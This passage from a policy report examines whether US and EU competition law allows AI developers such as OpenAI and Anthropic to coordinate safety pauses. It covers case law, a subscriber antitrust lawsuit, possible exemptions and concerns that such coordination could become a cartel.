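Zarkesh predicted "perfectly reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism", and said that even Anthropic might find it difficult to separate them from its competitive interests. Eight days after the letter appeared, Kaplan published three reasonable arguments against a limit based on loss. This fits the prediction, but an honest scientist would have raised the same objections. A constructive critic, unlike an obstructive one, offers an alternative that would also restrict his own company.

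Kaplan suggested other measures, which would cover Anthropic's own strong November model, and offered to collaborate. But he did not name a level at which Anthropic would stop, and neither had OpenAI. Until one of them does, the two companies can largely agree on measurement without either having to slow down.

The companies can also reduce how much they need to trust each other. Alder does not have to believe that Birch is well-meaning if evaluators would catch Birch cheating and the penalty would outweigh the gain. Zarkesh is right that some judgement calls would remain, for example over whether a safeguard is adequate. The companies could agree on who will settle those calls before a dispute arises, while neither knows which of them a decision would favour.

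### What had changed by 7 December

By 7 December, Zarkesh's letter was only 11 days old, and Kaplan had published his reply to OpenAI three days earlier. The clearest change since the letter was that both companies had published their loss curves and Anthropic had offered to share more data. Pachocki was still asking for an agreement. The Rupture Brief reported that he told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published that day, "We must establish a stopping point."

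Anthropic's delay is also still under way. In January the company will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training. Extending the delay while a rival pulled ahead would be the first sign of sustained action. Starting on time would be harder to interpret, unless the embedded evaluators can say publicly whether Anthropic met its own standard.

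## Whether competition law allows developers to agree to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to discuss how they might measure a joint limit on AI. Promising each other to obey such a limit would reassure them most, but it could break American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Each company can legally slow down on its own, and all of them can legally ask the government to slow everyone down.

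### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. A court first decides whether competitors made an agreement, then whether it restrained trade unreasonably.

Competitors can make an agreement without writing anything down. The Justice Department's manual says that an understanding or "meeting of the minds" is enough. Acting alike is not enough, because companies in a small industry watch each other and often reach the same decision separately. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a claim that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories, because the customers who sued had pointed to little more than the companies' similar behaviour.

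Suppose Alder, from the earlier invented example, publishes a letter asking Birch to delay its next model. If Birch reads it, decides that the model needs more testing and waits, the two have not made an agreement. If Birch offers to wait until March provided that Alder does too, and Alder accepts, they probably have. The case is harder if Birch publicly endorses the letter and then delays. A judge would look for further evidence, such as private meetings, or a delay so unprofitable that Birch would have chosen it only if it expected Alder to delay too. Such a delay is also good evidence that the letter changed Birch's behaviour, so a successful appeal can be hard to distinguish from a conspiracy.

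Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Companies cannot defend these agreements by pointing to good motives or results. For most other agreements, courts apply the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

An agreement to hold back AI models resembles a limit on output, so a court might condemn it outright. But courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's effects on competition, to unfamiliar arrangements and to industries that could not offer their product without some restrictions. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on how many players each side may field. AI developers could argue that a safety pause is unfamiliar, since no court has judged one. The sports comparison would help them less, because they already sell AI without a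 pause.

### Which forms of cooperation carry the most risk

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thought most safety cooperation would probably survive a challenge in court, but that uncertainty alone could put companies off. The table below ranks the main forms of cooperation, largely following his reasoning.

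| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Very low | Each company acts alone |
| Pausing alone, even after a rival's appeal | Low | There is no agreement |
| Sharing incident reports and safety methods | Low | Risk rises if companies also reveal prices or release dates |
| Testing each other's models | Low to moderate | Access to unreleased models may reveal a rival's plans |
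| Setting common safety standards | Moderate | Standards can shut out competitors or discourage extra effort |
| Sharing an auditor whose findings pause everyone | High | One company's failed test stops another company's work |
| Agreeing to limit capability or delay releases | Highest | It looks like a limit on output |

The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated and then dropped would have carried relatively little risk under competition law, because it covered only models already on sale.

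The two riskiest forms include versions of coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and similar models. Other developers hear of the failure and pause similar work, and all resume once they meet certain safety thresholds. In one version, the developers sign a contract with each other, which Felstead thought carried "a considerable risk". In another, each signs only with a shared auditor. He thought this could still amount to a joint limit on output, although an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason. If a law required the pause, obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

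Felstead also found a legal problem with OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival. OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's consent, but it would presumably need that consent to start assisting. Carrying out the promise might therefore create an illegal agreement, depending on the details, and OpenAI's board might need legal permission first.

By the same reasoning, what the companies did in November 2026 was legally safer than what they discussed. Anthropic presented its training delay as its own decision, and OpenAI made its loss curve public. An agreement to stop at a particular loss would belong in the bottom row of the table. A written contract, a deposit or a penalty for cheating could make such an agreement more credible, but would also make it easier to prove in court.

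### The carmakers and the engineers

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since the 1950s to delay pollution controls. The companies had a joint programme to research car pollution and share patents. The government said they had also agreed that none would install new equipment before the others, so none could gain by selling a cleaner car. They settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted a ban on conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

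AI developers could make a similar agreement in the name of safety, by promising to adopt a new safeguard only when everyone was ready. This would end the Race to the Top, because no company could attract researchers by doing more than its rivals. A common standard avoids this problem if it sets a minimum that companies are free to exceed. The case is a weaker argument against a joint pause, since the carmakers allegedly delayed the remedy, while AI developers would be delaying the product that might cause harm.

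The second case is a bigger obstacle to a pause. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics code that forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. AI companies now make a similar argument about a race to the bottom. The Supreme Court rejected the society's defence in 1978. Under the rule of reason, competitors can argue that their agreement helps competition, but they cannot argue that competition itself is dangerous, because only Congress can make that exception.

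*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, collected the views of antitrust experts. One thought the engineers' ruling arguably prevents officials and judges from weighing safety against a loss of competition. That expert also warned that if safety could justify such a loss, companies would soon offer many other social goals as excuses.

If that is right, developers would have to defend their cooperation by its effects on competition. They could defend shared tests fairly easily, because these help customers compare products. A joint pause would be much harder to defend, because its purpose is to make companies compete less on speed.

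### Amodei's request and Altman's reply

Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem in his September essay. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his suggestion that the US government mediate between developers "or at least enable" their discussions. He wrote that officials would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

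Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. The two men may have disagreed less than it seems, because Amodei wanted discussions that could lead to limits on the rate of progress, while Altman was referring to building public confidence in AI's safety. OpenAI could do some of that work through outside evaluators without agreeing on any limit.

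*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, also expected to manage without a waiver. He pointed out that airlines may share sensitive information to coordinate on safety. The Obama administration had also made clear that companies could share information to defend themselves against cyberattacks. These are good precedents for sharing incident reports and test results but poor ones for a slowdown, because permission to share safety information does not let airlines agree to cut flights.

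### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of breaking Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and ask for damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

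The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. They claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They rely on press reports and the executives' own words, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, they also cite the July staff statement, Lehane's remark that the companies had been cooperating for weeks, and a working group that the plaintiffs say had met regularly since July.

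The exchange about a waiver is central to their case. They argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew coordination might be illegal, and that Altman's reply shows they went ahead anyway. If a court accepted the first argument, executives would have good reason to stop asking in public whether a safety plan was legal.

The endorsements are weak evidence of an agreement, because none of the executives named a rate, a date or a measure of progress. The private talks could be more damaging. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which might reveal what the companies promised each other.

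The plaintiffs claim an unusual harm, because no price has risen. They argue that subscribers pay partly for a steady stream of improvements, so a slower stream at the same price is a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose competition would have made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 a month more to each subscriber. Each would have lost $24 in a year. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, so the companies would owe $72 per subscriber, or $720 million for 10 million subscribers. The plaintiffs concede that no effect on products has shown up yet, but they argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models.

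The plaintiffs do not claim that the executives' fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, and even for an antitrust exemption.

Levine reported that, as of 3 October, the companies had received the complaint but not yet responded. Their answers were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December. The court had not yet approved a class of subscribers, and the allegations were untested.

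In their defence, the companies could argue that they expressed similar opinions without agreeing on anything, that subscribers have lost nothing, or that a court should apply the rule of reason. OpenAI could add that it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. These arguments might win the case, but they would weaken the companies' reputation for cooperating on safety. To show that they had no agreement, they might have to argue that their endorsements committed them to nothing.

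### Legal routes that already exist

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can legally do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. How much they can do depends on whether they want to share information, set standards or slow down.

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggested that developers had avoided this route because a refusal to say would leave them more exposed than before. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions and doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Still, several of the Chamber's experts preferred this route to an exemption.

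**Research joint ventures.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research under a contract by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss, which in the subscription example would be $24 per person instead of $72. The law would probably cover joint work on safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead proposed amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific risk, have a time limit and remain open to review.

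**Joint petitioning.** Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for government action, so it is fairly safe legally. The rule would not protect a private slowdown that the companies arranged while waiting for an answer.

A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats, and Felstead thought a similar exemption for risks from frontier models had "considerable merit". In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill with antitrust exceptions to make safety coordination easier. Gold (2026) reported that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill. An exemption for sharing information would not by itself allow developers to agree to a pause.

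Felstead also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon had threatened to use against Anthropic in February. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that carry them out may gain a legal defence against antitrust claims. The Act may be the existing law best suited to a slowdown, because it can protect joint action as well as discussion. But the president would have to agree that slowing down helped national defence.

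Officials could also issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, to replace the ones they withdrew in December 2024. Under the old guidelines, officials presumed that some collaborations were lawful, for example if the partners held no more than 20% of a market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. Felstead doubted that these limits would help frontier developers and recommended a separate safe harbour for AI safety research.

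### The fear of a cartel

Neither Congress nor any federal agency has granted the companies an exemption. The White House Accord is voluntary, so they cannot argue that the law required them to cooperate.

The administration was sceptical from the start. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was concerned that regulations would keep new competitors out while an exemption let the established companies stop competing with each other. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, declined to prejudge the matter. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360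 described a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei had publicly requested.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the leaders' plans "a cartel by another name". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

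A joint slowdown could be profitable. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, and either would lose customers if it cut spending alone. If they agree to cut it by 30%, each saves $3 billion a year and neither loses customers to the other. A company that slows down by agreement therefore gives weaker evidence of its sincerity than one that slows down alone. The companies could reduce suspicion by spending the savings on safety, letting outside evaluators decide when the spending limit applies, and giving the agreement an end date.

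Gomez's objection is strongest against standards that the leaders write for everyone. A limit that applied only at the frontier would not hold back a smaller developer like Cohere, and might help it catch up.

Almost none of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts wanted Congress to create a special antitrust exemption, and most thought guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to make it safe. Such regulation would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies could slow down by obeying the law rather than by agreeing with each other to do so.

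### How European law differs

Developers that sell in the European Union would also have to comply with its competition law, so an American exemption would not be enough. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so officials can act against some coordination that falls short of an agreement. But the article allows restrictions that promote technical or economic progress if they are indispensable, give consumers a fair share of the benefit and do not eliminate competition. Developers might find it easier to present safety as a benefit to consumers here, but they would still have to show that nothing less than a joint slowdown would work.

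The EU also has a general exemption for some joint research, though companies usually have to judge for themselves whether they qualify. European officials have punished cooperation that held back a public benefit, as US officials tried to do in 1969. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

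The EU has given little sign that it would welcome a joint slowdown. Its antitrust chief said in September that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. However, the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so they don't need an agreement with rivals to set that minimum.
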